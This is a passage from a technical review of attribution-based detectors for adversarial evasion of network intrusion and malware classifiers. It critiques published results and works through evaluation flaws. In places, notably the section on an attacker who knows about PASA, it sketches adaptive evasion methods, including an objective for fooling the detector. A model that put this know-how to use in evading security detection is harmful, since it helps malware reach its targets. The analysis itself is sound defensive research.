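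Attributions can be manipulated too. Researchers have altered inputs in ways that substantially change the attributions but not the verdict. The defence assumes that a false verdict leaves traces in the attributions, so an attacker who could keep the benign verdict and make the attributions look ordinary could evade the second-stage detector. An attacker could also give harmless inputs unusual attributions, causing false alarms that lead the operator to raise the threshold.

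Bhusal and colleagues report that integrated gradients resisted manipulation better than plain gradients, whose attributions an attacker can make similar to those of the original image. They also cite research which found that completeness makes it hard to remove the difference between the attributions of an altered image and those of its original. This is plausible because completeness ties the sum of the attributions to the score, which the attack has to change.

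That protection is weaker for malware, because the attacker wants to match the attributions of a typical benign program rather than those of the original file. The evasive file and the benign program both have low scores, so their attributions can have the same sum under completeness. The attacker still has to match how the contributions are distributed among the features, and the malicious code limits how far they can change that distribution.

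Defenders reply that fooling two models takes more work than fooling one. If the base classifier is fixed, every input that gets past both models also gets past the classifier alone, so adding a detector can't give the attacker more options. Malware must also still run and do its damage, which reduces the options further. The slow attack that Bhusal and colleagues ran on their own detector's attributions, described earlier, is an example of the extra work.

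If passing both models only takes more computing time, the protection is weak, because a malware author can do the computation once and send the resulting file to thousands of targets. The protection would be much stronger if very few working programs could pass both models. Neither Fidel and colleagues nor Maseno and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade their detectors. Fidel and colleagues say such an attack would be difficult because SHAP values aren't differentiable, but that only makes suitable inputs harder to find, and they may still exist.

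## Detectors trained on clean samples only, and their results on network traffic

A second-stage detector can also train on clean samples alone. It learns what ordinary attribution vectors look like and flags any input whose vector doesn't fit that pattern. The defender doesn't have to guess which attacks to train on, whereas ML-LOO was weak against FGSM after training on Carlini-Wagner. Clean samples are also easier to obtain, because an operator already has plenty of ordinary traffic. To train on attacks, the operator would have to run every known attack again each time someone retrained the base classifier.

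The defender sets the threshold on held-out clean samples, as for a supervised detector, so the false positive rate should stay near the chosen level as long as new traffic resembles those samples. This procedure does not control the detection rate, which depends on how far an attack moves the attribution vector.

The drawback is that the detector treats every departure as suspicious, whatever caused it. *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off in ordinary intrusion detection. Systems that model normal activity can catch undisclosed attacks, but they tend to have high false positive rates. They also learn the wrong model if the supposedly normal data contains malicious activity. A second-stage detector would have the same problem if its clean training set contained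 undetected evasive samples.

### An autoencoder for attribution vectors

Sharma and colleagues built a detector of this kind for CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from a testbed of 105 real devices. They merged all attack types into one malicious class and trained a feedforward neural network as the base classifier. Their second-stage detector, the autoencoder, compresses each vector of 39 SHAP values into fewer numbers, then estimates the original values from them. The compressed form is too small to encode arbitrary vectors, so the autoencoder relies on regularities in its training data and should reconstruct unfamiliar vectors poorly.

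The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute SHAP vectors *zᵢ* for clean training flows with DeepExplainer, using a background set of clean training flows.
2. Train the autoencoder *A* to minimise the average squared error, (1/*K*) Σ ‖*zᵢ* − *A*(*zᵢ*)‖², over the *K* training vectors.
3. Compute the error for each flow in a clean validation set, and set the threshold *τ* at the 99th percentile.
4. For a new flow *x* with SHAP vector *z*, compute the error *s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *A*(*z*)‖².
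5. Flag the flow if *s*(*x*) is greater than *τ*.

The threshold came to 0.02. Sharma and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 clean flows and on 10,000 altered flows for each of three attacks. They compared it with a model they describe as adversarially trained.

| | SHAP autoencoder | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean flows flagged, of 10,000 | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM flows missed, of 10,000 | 52 | 1,023 |
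| PGD flows missed, of 10,000 | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool flows missed, of 10,000 | 96 | 3,351 |
| AUC, FGSM / PGD / DeepFool | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.990 / 0.995 / 0.969 |

The false positive rate is 0.45% and the detection rate is at least 99% for every attack, by far the best published figures for attribution-based detection on traffic covered so far in this report. A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 100 of 10,000 clean flows, not 45. A small validation set or rounding the threshold to 0.02 could explain the difference.

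The comparison model is hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues describe it in two conflicting ways. In one passage, they write that it learned from FGSM samples, and in another, that both models are autoencoders trained exclusively on clean data. Adversarial training also normally makes a classifier resist altered inputs and doesn't produce a detector for them. Outperforming this model doesn't establish that attributions helped because, as mentioned earlier, there is no comparison with the same autoencoder on the raw flow features.

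### A changed pattern or a changed verdict

A more serious problem with the results is that the autoencoder may have been trained only on malicious traffic. One equation in the paper defines its input as the SHAP vectors of flows whose true label is malicious. If Sharma and colleagues followed that equation, "clean" in their experiment means unaltered malicious traffic, and the autoencoder never learned what the attributions of a benign flow look like.

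This matters because, by completeness, the sum of a flow's SHAP values rises and falls with its score. The base classifier gives nearly all unaltered malicious flows a high score, so their SHAP values have a high sum. A successful evasion lowers the score and so the sum. The autoencoder may be flagging evasive flows simply because its training data contained no vectors with low sums. Ordinary benign flows also have low sums.

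Suppose, with invented numbers, that flows have three features and the average background score is 0.5. The attributions of clean malicious flows are all multiples of (2, 1, 1), so a simple autoencoder can store each vector as one number, *h* = (2*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + *φ*₃) / 6, and restore it as (2*h*, *h*, *h*). The threshold is 0.02.

| Flow | Score | Attribution vector | Total | Restored vector | Error |
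|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, malicious | 0.98 | (0.24, 0.12, 0.12) | 0.48 | (0.24, 0.12, 0.12) | 0 |
| Evasive | 0.10 | (0.10, −0.30, −0.20) | −0.40 | (−0.10, −0.05, −0.05) | 0.125 |
| Clean, benign | 0.02 | (0, −0.24, −0.24) | −0.48 | (−0.16, −0.08, −0.08) | 0.077 |
| Clean, benign, mirror image | 0.02 | (−0.24, −0.12, −0.12) | −0.48 | (−0.24, −0.12, −0.12) | 0 |

The detector catches the evasive flow, but it also flags the first benign flow. A test with only malicious flows in the clean set would miss this false alarm. A low total doesn't guarantee a large error. The benign flow in the last row has exactly the reverse of the malicious attributions, and the autoencoder happens to restore it perfectly. The equation alone therefore can't show whether the real autoencoder flags benign traffic, so this has to be measured.

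In this case, the published figures would prove little, because a much simpler rule could also score well. The rule flags every flow that the base classifier labels benign. On a clean set of malicious flows, its false positive rate is the share that the classifier misses, and its detection rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Both figures would look excellent with an accurate classifier and effective attacks, but in daily use the rule would flag nearly all legitimate traffic.

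Restricting the detector to flows that the base classifier labels malicious wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful evasion is never among them.

The equation may also be a slip. When a network has one output per class, SHAP software can return a separate set of attributions for each output, and users routinely select the set for the malicious class. If Sharma and colleagues meant to describe this step, their clean set would also contain benign flows, and the autoencoder would have learned from both high and low totals. But the paper gives only one false positive rate for all clean flows together. If 2% of the 10,000 clean test flows were benign, the 45 false positives could include anywhere from none to 22% of those 200 benign flows.

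The pattern of misses fits the explanation based on scores, but it could fit others too. DeepFool, which produced the most misses, stops soon after the verdict changes, so the score stays near the decision threshold. PGD usually pushes the score much further, and the detector missed none of its flows. But PGD also makes larger edits than DeepFool, which could disturb the attributions in other ways.

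Sharma and colleagues don't report how often the attacks fooled the base classifier, and that rate could count against the explanation. Their "attack success rate" is the share of altered flows that the second-stage detector missed. If the base classifier still labeled many of the altered flows malicious and the detector flagged them anyway, the detector must have responded to something other than the verdict. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that FGSM fooled their neural networks 63.7% of the time at a moderate strength. At a similar rate here, more than a third of the flagged FGSM flows would have kept their original verdict.

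The published SHAP values don't help decide the matter. The values in every column run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so Sharma and colleagues evidently rescaled them, which removed the totals.

A better design would train the autoencoder on clean flows that the base classifier labels benign, and test it on evasive flows and other clean flows with the same label. The label then couldn't separate evasive flows from clean ones, because it would be the same for every input. The classifier's score still could, if evasive flows score closer to the threshold than clean ones, so the autoencoder should be compared with a detector that uses only that score.

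### Noise as a test

PASA, the noise-based detector that Bhusal and colleagues designed, needs no second neural network. For an input *x*, it does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every feature to get *x*′. The standard deviation of the noise is a constant, called the spread, times the difference between the largest and smallest values in *x*.
2. Measure the change in the logits, *δ*₁ = ‖*Z*(*x*′) − *Z*(*x*)‖₁, where *Z* is the vector with one logit per class.
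3. Measure the change in the integrated gradients, *δ*₂ = ‖*IG*(*x*′) − *IG*(*x*)‖₁, adding up the absolute changes over all features.
4. Compare *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ with their thresholds.

To set the thresholds, Bhusal and colleagues measured both changes on 5,000 clean training samples, then chose the values that gave false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on separate clean samples.

PASA learns its thresholds from clean samples, but choosing the spread of its noise requires known attacks. For traffic, its developers started with a spread of 0.0001 and raised it in steps of 0.0001. They tested the detector at each level on a validation set of clean and adversarial samples, and kept the level that worked best, 0.0005. The best level for ImageNet was 0.35, 700 times as large. The paper's title calls the method "attack agnostic" and "unsupervised", which is accurate only once the spread is fixed.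 A stricter test would choose the spread with some attacks and measure the detection rate on others.

Clean samples also don't show which side of the threshold is suspicious. The suspicious side differed between MNIST and CIFAR-10, as described earlier, and it can even depend on the attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the change in logits alone had an AUC of 0.77 against the weakest version of FGSM and 0.13 against PGD of the same strength. Reversing the test would have turned the 0.13 into 0.87. Flagging both unusually large and unusually small changes would avoid the choice, but it would split the permitted false positives between the two sides.

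The paper also contains two incompatible decision rules. PASA flags an input if either measurement fails its threshold in the description of the method, but only if both fail in the description of the experiments. If each threshold alone flagged 5% of clean samples and the two measurements were independent, the first rule would flag 9.75% of clean samples and the second 0.25%. The measurements are probably correlated, which would bring both rates closer to 5%, but an operator who wanted to reproduce a particular false positive rate would still need to know which rule Bhusal and colleagues used.

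### PASA on network traffic

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, in which other researchers had fixed errors in the features and labels. PASA's AUC was 0.99 against FGSM and BIM, 0.98 against PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and 0.97 against Auto-PGD. The threshold on attribution spread did far worse when retested on the same data.

They report detection rates at fixed false positive rates only for images, not for traffic. In the image tests with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99, PASA detected between 65% and 100% of adversarial images at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, leaving out one misprinted value of 958.2%. At 5%, it detected between 94% and 100%, and at 10%, at least 98%. With the AUCs reported for traffic, PASA could therefore miss anywhere from none to about a third of the attacks at the 1% setting.

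The base classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. The paper's section on traffic gives 99.04%, but a summary table in the appendix gives 80.18% for the same dataset. This affects the result because Bhusal and colleagues drew their test samples only from inputs that the base classifier had labelled correctly. If the lower figure is right, they left out about a fifth of the traffic, probably including many of the flows that are hardest to distinguish from attacks.

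Bhusal and colleagues use "benign" for unaltered inputs, and they don't state how many of the unaltered flows were legitimate traffic. If the base classifier labels a different share of flows as legitimate in the clean group than in the altered group, part of the AUC could come from a difference between the two classes. For instance, the classifier might be more sensitive to noise when it labels a flow as legitimate.

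For traffic, PASA may be close to a much simpler test. The features run from 0 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The weakest image attack in the paper can shift a pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, which is roughly 60 times that standard deviation. The base classifier has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, each of which outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network is linear within small regions, and noise this small will usually stay inside one region. The change in a logit is then the gradient multiplied by the noise, so *δ*₁ depends on how steep the score is at that point and on one random draw of noise.

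The luck is considerable. Suppose the noise changes a logit by a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation *r* times as large in one group of flows as in the other. The AUC for the size of the change is then

AUC = (2/π) × arctan(*r*).

An AUC of 0.98 requires *r* to be about 32. Either the gradients of clean and adversarial flows differ enormously, or most of the signal comes from *δ*₂, which sums changes over all features and so depends less on chance. Bhusal and colleagues tested the two measurements separately on images but not on traffic. A useful comparison would be a threshold on the gradient's length, which takes one backward pass and needs no noise or integrated gradients.

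Bhusal and colleagues left out MagNet, which runs an autoencoder on raw inputs, because its designers had proposed it for images. But an autoencoder can take any list of numbers, and Sharma and colleagues' detector uses one on flow attributions. Together, the two groups had what they needed to test whether an autoencoder on raw flow features would do as well as one on attributions.

PASA needs two predictions and two attribution vectors per input. On a 12 GB graphics card, it took an average of 0.0156 seconds per image, compared with 0.054 seconds for thresholding the attribution spread and 0.0007 for MagNet. PASA should run faster on flows because the base network is much smaller, but Bhusal and colleagues give no timings for traffic.

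### Why Gaussian noise doesn't suit yes/no features

Noise has a natural meaning for an image, since cameras produce it and a slightly noisier photograph is still a photograph, but not for a feature that records whether an app requests a permission. Noise might change a 1 to 1.0004 or a 0 to −0.0007, and no app can have either value. Bhusal and colleagues' traffic data also contains such features, because they converted each category into a set of yes/no features. Adding noise therefore produces flows with a value slightly above 1 for one protocol and slightly above or below 0 for the others.

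On Drebin vectors, nearly all of the noise would fall on features the app doesn't have. In a vector of 10,000 positions with 50 ones, 99.5% of the positions are zeros. If the weights are all of similar size, about 99.5% of the variation in the score would also come from absent features. The result would therefore describe the classifier and contain little information about the app. As shown earlier, the usual linear classifier's response to noise depends on the app only through the scale of the noise.

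In a tree ensemble, by contrast, the noise doesn't change the score of any input, clean or altered, because a tree usually splits a yes/no feature at 0.5 and noise of 0.0005 never moves a 0 or a 1 across that threshold. Integrated gradients don't work on trees either, so PASA can't protect a LightGBM classifier without major changes.

Randomly flipping features would at least produce legal values, but the rate is hard to choose. In a 10,000-position vector, flipping one position in a thousand adds about ten features, which is a noticeable change to an app with 50. With all 545,000 Drebin positions, the same rate adds about 545 features, far more than the app's own.

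A more careful approach would generate random variations the way El-Mahmoud and colleagues do for their version of LIME. They pick a protocol, draw values for the yes/no features from those in the training data, add noise only to the continuous features, and repair the result so that it obeys the protocol's rules. For Android apps, a similar method could add or remove features as often as they change between successive versions of real apps. PASA would then need new thresholds and tests, because its published results all come from Gaussian noise.

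### An attacker who knows about PASA

Bhusal and colleagues' attack on their own detector, described earlier, lowered its AUC from 0.98 to 0.69 when it targeted both logits and attributions. The attack minimises

*L*₁ + *c* × ‖*IG*(*x*\*) − *IG*(*x*)‖₂ + ‖*Z*(*x*\*) − *Z*(*x*)‖₂,

where *x* is the original image, *x*\* the altered one, *L*₁ the usual loss that makes the classifier give the wrong answer, and *c* a constant. Since minimising this directly proved inefficient, the attack starts with a number of ordinary PGD steps. The altered images were only slightly further from the originals than with PGD, with an average distance of 2.7 instead of 2.6.

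This attack has a built-in conflict. The last term pulls the logits back towards those of the original image, while *L*₁ demands a different verdict, and identical logits would give an identical verdict. PASA doesn't check either condition. It compares each input with a noisy copy of itself, so the attacker only needs *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ to be as large as they typically are for clean inputs. An attack could aim for that directly by minimising

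*L*₁ + *a* × (*δ*₁ − *m*₁)² + *b* × (*δ*₂ − *m*₂)²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are typical values for clean samples, *a* and *b* are constants, and the attacker averages over several draws of noise. Bhusal and colleagues point out that predictions and attributions are both differentiable, so nothing obvious prevents this. They didn't test it, and the AUC of 0.69 is better read as an upper limit on PASA's performance against an informed attacker.

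They also applied the other four detectors to the images from the combined attack. Two of the AUCs rose, although the paper describes all of them as considerably lower. Feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after filtering an image, rose from 0.13 to 0.54, and TWS from 0.14 to 0.35. MagNet fell from 0.91 to 0.51, and the spread threshold from 0.68 to 0.59. All five detectors' AUCs moved closer to 0.5.

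The attack's computing time would protect an intrusion detector less than it protected the image classifier. A flow classifier with two small hidden layers needs far less computation for each gradient than a deep ResNet, so the attack might still be fast enough to be practical even if it slowed 400-fold, as it did on images. All the tests with an informed attacker used CIFAR-10 images, so this has not been tested on traffic.

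Sharma and colleagues also describe their attacker as having full access, but only to the base classifier, and none of their three attacks takes the autoencoder into account. Whether an attacker who knew about the autoencoder could evade it depends on which attribution vectors it accepts. If it accepts only vectors with the high totals of malicious flows, no evasive flow can match them, because completeness ties a low classifier score to a low total. The attacker would fail, but legitimate traffic would set off the same alarms. If the autoencoder also accepts the vectors of benign flows, the attacker can imitate those by adding the reconstruction error to the attack's objective.

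### Whether the altered flows could cross a network

Sharma and colleagues, Bhusal and colleagues, and Maseno and colleagues all used feature-space attacks, and none turned the altered vectors back into packets. The CIC-IoT2023 features, for example, include the smallest, average and largest packet size, which are all equal in a flood of identical packets. FGSM moves each feature up or down separately, so it can raise the minimum and lower the maximum, producing a flow that cannot exist because its minimum packet size exceeds its maximum. Such errors help a detector trained only on clean samples more than most detectors, because clean data contains no impossible flows.

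El-Mahmoud and colleagues partly answer how much attackers lose when they have to obey the rules. After each attack on their neural networks, they repaired the altered flows. Besides obeying the rules on packet lengths and TCP flags mentioned earlier, a repaired flow needed a non-negative duration, exactly one protocol, and a packet-length range equal to the maximum minus the minimum.

With attacks of moderate strength, which can shift each scaled feature by up to 0.1, the repair reduced FGSM's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%. About four fifths of the evasions still succeeded. The repair came after the attack and sometimes cancelled its effect, so an attacker who searched only among flows that obey the rules could probably evade detection more often. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that attack to future work.

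The attributions still changed after the repair, which is encouraging for the defence. For the most stable method, DeepLIFT with a training example as its baseline, the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors averaged 0.452 over FGSM attacks of increasing strength. The audit has no comparable figure for harmless changes.

The attributions also did not clearly show which features an attack had altered. The top-ranked feature was an altered one in only 6.4% of cases with standard LIME and 15.2% with the protocol-aware version. Altered features ranked 73rd on average with standard LIME and 41st with the protocol-aware version. A detector might still recognise the overall pattern, but an analyst who looked at the top of the list to see what the attacker had changed would usually be misled.

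A flow can obey these rules and still be impossible. For example, a flow might have ten packets with an average length of 100 bytes, a minimum of 40 and a maximum of 1,400. The lengths are in the right order, but the ten packets total only 1,000 bytes, so none can be 1,400 bytes long. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between flows that obey the stated rules, flows that resemble observed traffic, and flows that an actual sequence of packets would produce, but they enforced only the stated rules.

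An attacker might be unable to create a flow even if it could exist. Many flow statistics depend on the other machine's replies, which the attacker controls only indirectly. The traffic also has to keep doing harm. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the time between packets was one of the features whose attribution rose most. An attacker can easily increase this time by sending packets more slowly, but a flood sent slowly enough no longer overwhelms its target.

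A realistic experiment would therefore start by delaying, padding or adding packets in a working attack. The researchers would send the modified traffic across a test network and check that the attack still succeeded before extracting features from the captured traffic. They would then run the base classifier and compute the attributions for the flows that evaded it. The clean set would need legitimate flows with similar delays and padding, since congestion and ordinary software can cause both.

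## Evidence on Android and Windows malware

No published study appears to have tested a second-stage detector that uses attributions on Drebin or EMBER features, so the evidence on malware is indirect. One detector uses a neural network's activations and weights instead of attributions, and several studies compute attributions without using them to flag individual files. Most of these studies edited feature vectors rather than working programs.

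### A detector that uses activations and weights

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It represents each run of a base classifier as a graph, in which the nodes are neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold and the edges are the learned weights between them. A second neural network, trained on labelled graphs, then classifies the input as adversarial or not. In a fully connected layer, a neuron contributes its activation times the weight to the next neuron, so the graph contains the quantities that go into an attribution but no attribution vector.

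The study used its detector to protect two neural networks. One was trained on EMBER and was 94.56% accurate. The other was trained on records of what Windows programs did in Cuckoo, an isolated test environment, and was 95.48% accurate. The study used one attack on each network, and both attacks edited feature vectors. The detector was 100% accurate, with an AUC of 1.0, on both datasets when it was trained and tested on the same attack.

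The paper nevertheless reports a detection rate of 0.0 at a 1% false positive rate for both. Perfect separation should give a rate of 100%. Ben Hmida and Khan say the measure becomes unreliable in such cases, so the zeros are probably a calculation artefact. The same kind of detector caught 89% to 99% of altered CIFAR-10 images at that false positive rate.

The detector may have scored perfectly mainly because the attacks were easy to detect. The edited vectors may contain values that no real file could have, and Ben Hmida and Khan didn't train a version of the detector on the raw features. The average EMBER graph has 2,702 nodes, more than the number of features in an EMBER vector, so the nodes may include the raw features. They also didn't test an attack aimed at the detector, or train the detector on one malware attack and test it on another.

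The computing time is unclear too. The paper estimates 5 to 10 milliseconds to extract a graph from the EMBER network, but its table of measurements gives 24.64 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 files would take almost three days.

### How evenly a classifier spreads its attributions

Melis and colleagues used attributions to compare whole classifiers. They reasoned that a classifier that relies on a few features is easy to evade, because an attacker only has to outweigh those few. A classifier whose attributions are spread evenly over many features should therefore be more resistant to attacks that add a few features.

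They measured evenness in two ways. Let *m* be the number of attributions considered, and let *F*(*k*) be the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the *k* largest. The measures are

*E*₁ = [2 / (*m* − 1)] × [*m* − Σ *F*(*k*)], summed over *k* from 1 to *m*, and

*E*₂ = Σ |*φᵢ*| / (*m* × max |*φᵢ*|).

Both measures equal 1 when all attributions have the same size. If only one attribution is non-zero, *E*₁ is 0 and *E*₂ is 1/*m*. For the vector (2, 1, 1, 0), the values of *F* are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so *E*₁ is (2/3) × (4 − 3.25) = 0.5, and *E*₂ is 4 / (4 × 2) = 0.5. Both measures ignore signs, so they give the same values for (2, −1, −1, 0) and cannot detect the near-cancellation of positive and negative contributions described earlier.

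The experiments used Drebin features from two collections of apps. The Drebin collection has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. The five base classifiers were a linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, ridge regression, an SVM with a nonlinear (RBF) kernel, and Sec-SVM, an SVM variant with capped weights that Demontis and colleagues designed to resist evasion.

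The attacker knew each classifier completely and could only add features. Melis and colleagues edited feature vectors without building the altered apps. They scored robustness by averaging *e*^(−loss) over attacks of increasing size. The loss is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The table gives the correlation between robustness and *E*₁, which is computed from integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The rank correlation compares only the ordering of the samples.

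| Base classifier | Drebin: Pearson | Drebin: rank | Tesseract: Pearson | Tesseract: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| RBF SVM | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The relationship is strong for the nonlinear classifier and much weaker for most of the linear ones on the newer apps. The *p*-values for Tesseract are all below 0.01 according to the text, but the table gives only "below 0.1" for the Pearson correlation with ridge regression. The plain gradient was not useful as an attribution. It is the same for every app when the classifier is linear, and for the RBF SVM its Pearson correlation with robustness was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract.

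App size could account for part of these correlations. The paper sets *m* to 1,000, so an app with 200 features can get a higher evenness than an app with 40 just by having more features. The two example apps imply *m* values of about 43 and 204, probably the number of features in each app. If the correlations used the fixed 1,000, they partly reflect differences in app size among the malware.

Melis and colleagues also compared average evenness with the share of malware each classifier still detected under attack, at a 1% false positive rate. Evenness was again related to robustness for attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input. Sec-SVM detected slightly less unaltered malware than the others, but an attacker needed more than 20 additions per app on average to evade it. This is because Sec-SVM caps its weights, and with a typical cap of 0.25, lowering the score by 5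 takes at least 20 additions. Sec-SVM was also built to have even weights, so with only five classifiers, it may account for much of the relationship between evenness and robustness.

These results can help a developer choose a base classifier, but an operator can't use them to determine whether someone has altered a particular app. That would require comparing the distributions of evenness for clean and evasive apps under the same classifier, which the paper doesn't give. The correlations within each classifier do compare individual samples, but they show how hard malware would be to disguise, not whether someone has already disguised it.

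One of the printed examples suggests that detectors that look for cancellation between positive and negative attributions could mistakenly flag unaltered apps. It lists the ten largest attributions for an unaltered app from the FakeInstaller family, which sends texts to premium-rate numbers. With the RBF SVM, permission to send texts accounts for 10.35% of the total absolute attribution and counts towards malware, while the event that marks an app as launchable accounts for 8.89% and counts towards benign software. The six positive entries among the ten sum to 37.0% and the four negative ones to 25.4%, so their gross total is 5.4 times their net total. The app's other features could raise or lower this ratio.

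With Sec-SVM, the ten largest attributions for the same app are all positive, and each accounts for 3.39% to 3.51% of the total. A cancellation test might therefore work better with a classifier that has capped weights. The attacker would also have to add more features, which would give the test more to detect. This combination seems worth trying, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

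### Whether attributions identify the altered features

If an evasion leaves a recognisable pattern in the attributions, the features the attacker changed should be among those that pull the score towards benign. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) tested this on eight classifiers. Five used CuckooTrace, two used EMBER and one used MNIST digits. CuckooTrace is a collection of 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, with 1,549 yes/no features that record which system functions, files and libraries a program used when it ran.

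The attacks changed features in a malware sample's feature vector until the classifier labeled it benign. On CuckooTrace they only added features, and on EMBER they kept each value within its permitted range. Amich and Eshete edited only the vectors and explicitly left working programs out of the study. They computed attributions with LIME for malware and SHAP for digits.

For each altered sample, they calculated the share of changed features whose attribution points away from the true class, which for malware means towards benign. They counted a sample as highly correlated if this share exceeded 50%. They also calculated the share that points towards the true class, against the attacker's goal.

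| Data and base classifier | Highly correlated samples | Changes pointing to the true class |
|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| EMBER, neural network | 96.7% | 4.9% |
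| MNIST, neural network | 44.3% | 49.4% |

(The printed formula divides by all altered samples, but only about 44% of them fooled LightGBM. The 95.0% must therefore be a share of the successful ones.)

On average across the eight classifiers, 55% of samples were highly correlated, and 36% of changes pointed to the true class. The link was strong on EMBER and weak almost everywhere else. In the random forest, most changes pointed to malware even though the verdict had changed to benign.

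The figure can be low even when the attributions are accurate. The attacker didn't know how the classifier worked and could easily have made useless changes, which accurate attributions would not mark as benign. The measure also ignores how much each feature contributes. Suppose an attacker adds four features that contribute −1.0 each and six that contribute +0.1 each. The score falls by 3.4, but only 40% of the changes point to benign, so the sample doesn't count as highly correlated. A second-stage detector that used the size of the attributions could still find the four large ones.

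Inaccurate attributions are another possible cause, as Amich and Eshete note that LIME's linear model may describe random forests badly and that its results vary between runs. They also found the reverse mismatch, in which most changes pointed to benign but the classifier still labelled the file malicious. This happened with logistic regression and with all three kinds of tree model on CuckooTrace. A majority of changes pointing to benign is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an evasion.

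The link grew stronger when Amich and Eshete computed attributions before the attack and changed only features that supported the malicious verdict. The share of highly correlated samples rose from 35.0% to 96.3% for logistic regression, but only from 36.1% to 48.5% for the random forest. The attack also became more effective. LightGBM's accuracy on altered malware fell from 56.1% to 27.2%, and that of four of the five CuckooTrace classifiers fell to zero. An attacker can thus use attributions to choose edits, but those edits may also show up more clearly in the attributions.

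### The same question on Drebin features

Lu and Thing (2021), in *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?*, looked for added permissions in altered Drebin vectors. They trained an RBF SVM and BERT, a neural network for text, on a balanced set of malicious and benign apps. The SVM detected 96.8% of malware at a false positive rate of 4.25%, and BERT detected 95.9% at 4.20%. These false positive rates are about four times the 1% that Melis and colleagues used, so the two studies' base classifiers aren't directly comparable.

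A search algorithm added permissions to the feature vectors of 200 malicious apps, producing 29,821 vectors that evaded both classifiers. Lu and Thing didn't build the corresponding apps. They applied their own attribution method to about 500 vectors per classifier, sampled evenly across levels of confidence in the benign verdict. The table gives the share of these vectors in which more than a given proportion of the added permissions got a positive attribution, which marks a permission as relevant to the benign verdict.

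| Source of the added permissions | Base classifier | Over 40% positive | Over 50% positive | Over 90% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign apps | SVM | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Benign apps | BERT | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| Malicious apps | SVM | 94% | 68% | 13% |
| Malicious apps | BERT | 95% | 64% | 19% |

When the added permissions came from benign apps, the method gave a positive attribution to only 40% to 50% of them in the median vector, so an analyst would have missed half or more. Surprisingly, it did better with permissions taken from malware. Lu and Thing explain this by the way added features combine with existing ones.

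The method itself may be the cause. It varies each feature, records how much the score changes, and chooses attributions that sum to 1 and minimise the variance of the weighted changes. Lu and Thing intend influential features to get high attributions, but the printed formula seems to give them low ones. If two features cause unrelated changes with variances of 4 and 1, and the first gets attribution *a*, the variance to be minimised is 4*a*² + (1 − *a*)². This is lowest at *a* = 0.2, so the more influential feature gets 0.2 and the other gets 0.8.

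Lu and Thing computed the BERT attributions on an SVM trained to imitate BERT, which further weakens those results. The SVM agrees closely with BERT on ordinary apps but could respond differently to the altered ones. The study therefore shows little about whether SHAP or integrated gradients would find the added permissions.

For the SVM, the results depended strongly on its confidence. In every vector that it labelled benign with a score above 0.9, more than 40% of the added permissions got positive attributions. For scores between 0.5 and 0.6, this happened in only 28% to 45% of vectors, depending on how many permissions the attacker had added. If the pattern holds for better attribution methods, evasions that barely succeed would be the hardest to explain from their attributions.

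### One change in a program, many changes in the vector

An analyst can often follow an evasion that uses Drebin features one feature at a time. Each feature the attacker adds is a named entry, such as a permission or a function call, and in a linear classifier with a baseline of zeros, adding it leaves the other attributions unchanged. The analyst can check whether any code uses an added permission, or whether a harmless-looking component ever runs.

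This is much harder on EMBER features. Suppose an attacker appends 200,000 zero bytes to a 200,000-byte file in which 20% of the bytes are already zeros. The share of zeros rises to 60%, and the share of every other byte value is halved. File size and entropy values change too, so the attributions of hundreds of features may shift at once, some towards malicious and others towards benign.

This casts doubt on the strong link that Amich and Eshete found on EMBER. They changed features separately, which gives the attacker much finer control than editing a file does. In a real file, a change that helps the evasion can cause others that hinder it, so the share of changes pointing to benign could be much lower than 95%.

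Summing the attributions in each group of features would make them easier to interpret. For example, the 256 histogram entries would become one number. Completeness makes these sums meaningful, since they still add up to the change in score. However, redundancy can shift attribution between groups, as the tests by Mohseni and colleagues showed, and positive and negative attributions within a group can cancel in the sum.

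*Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* studies attacks that are closer to real ones. It compares altered Windows malware with the original files to identify which features change in importance to a LightGBM classifier. This can explain how an attack works, but it requires the original for comparison, as does the drift measure that Maseno and colleagues applied to traffic.

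### Working malware and a detector without attributions

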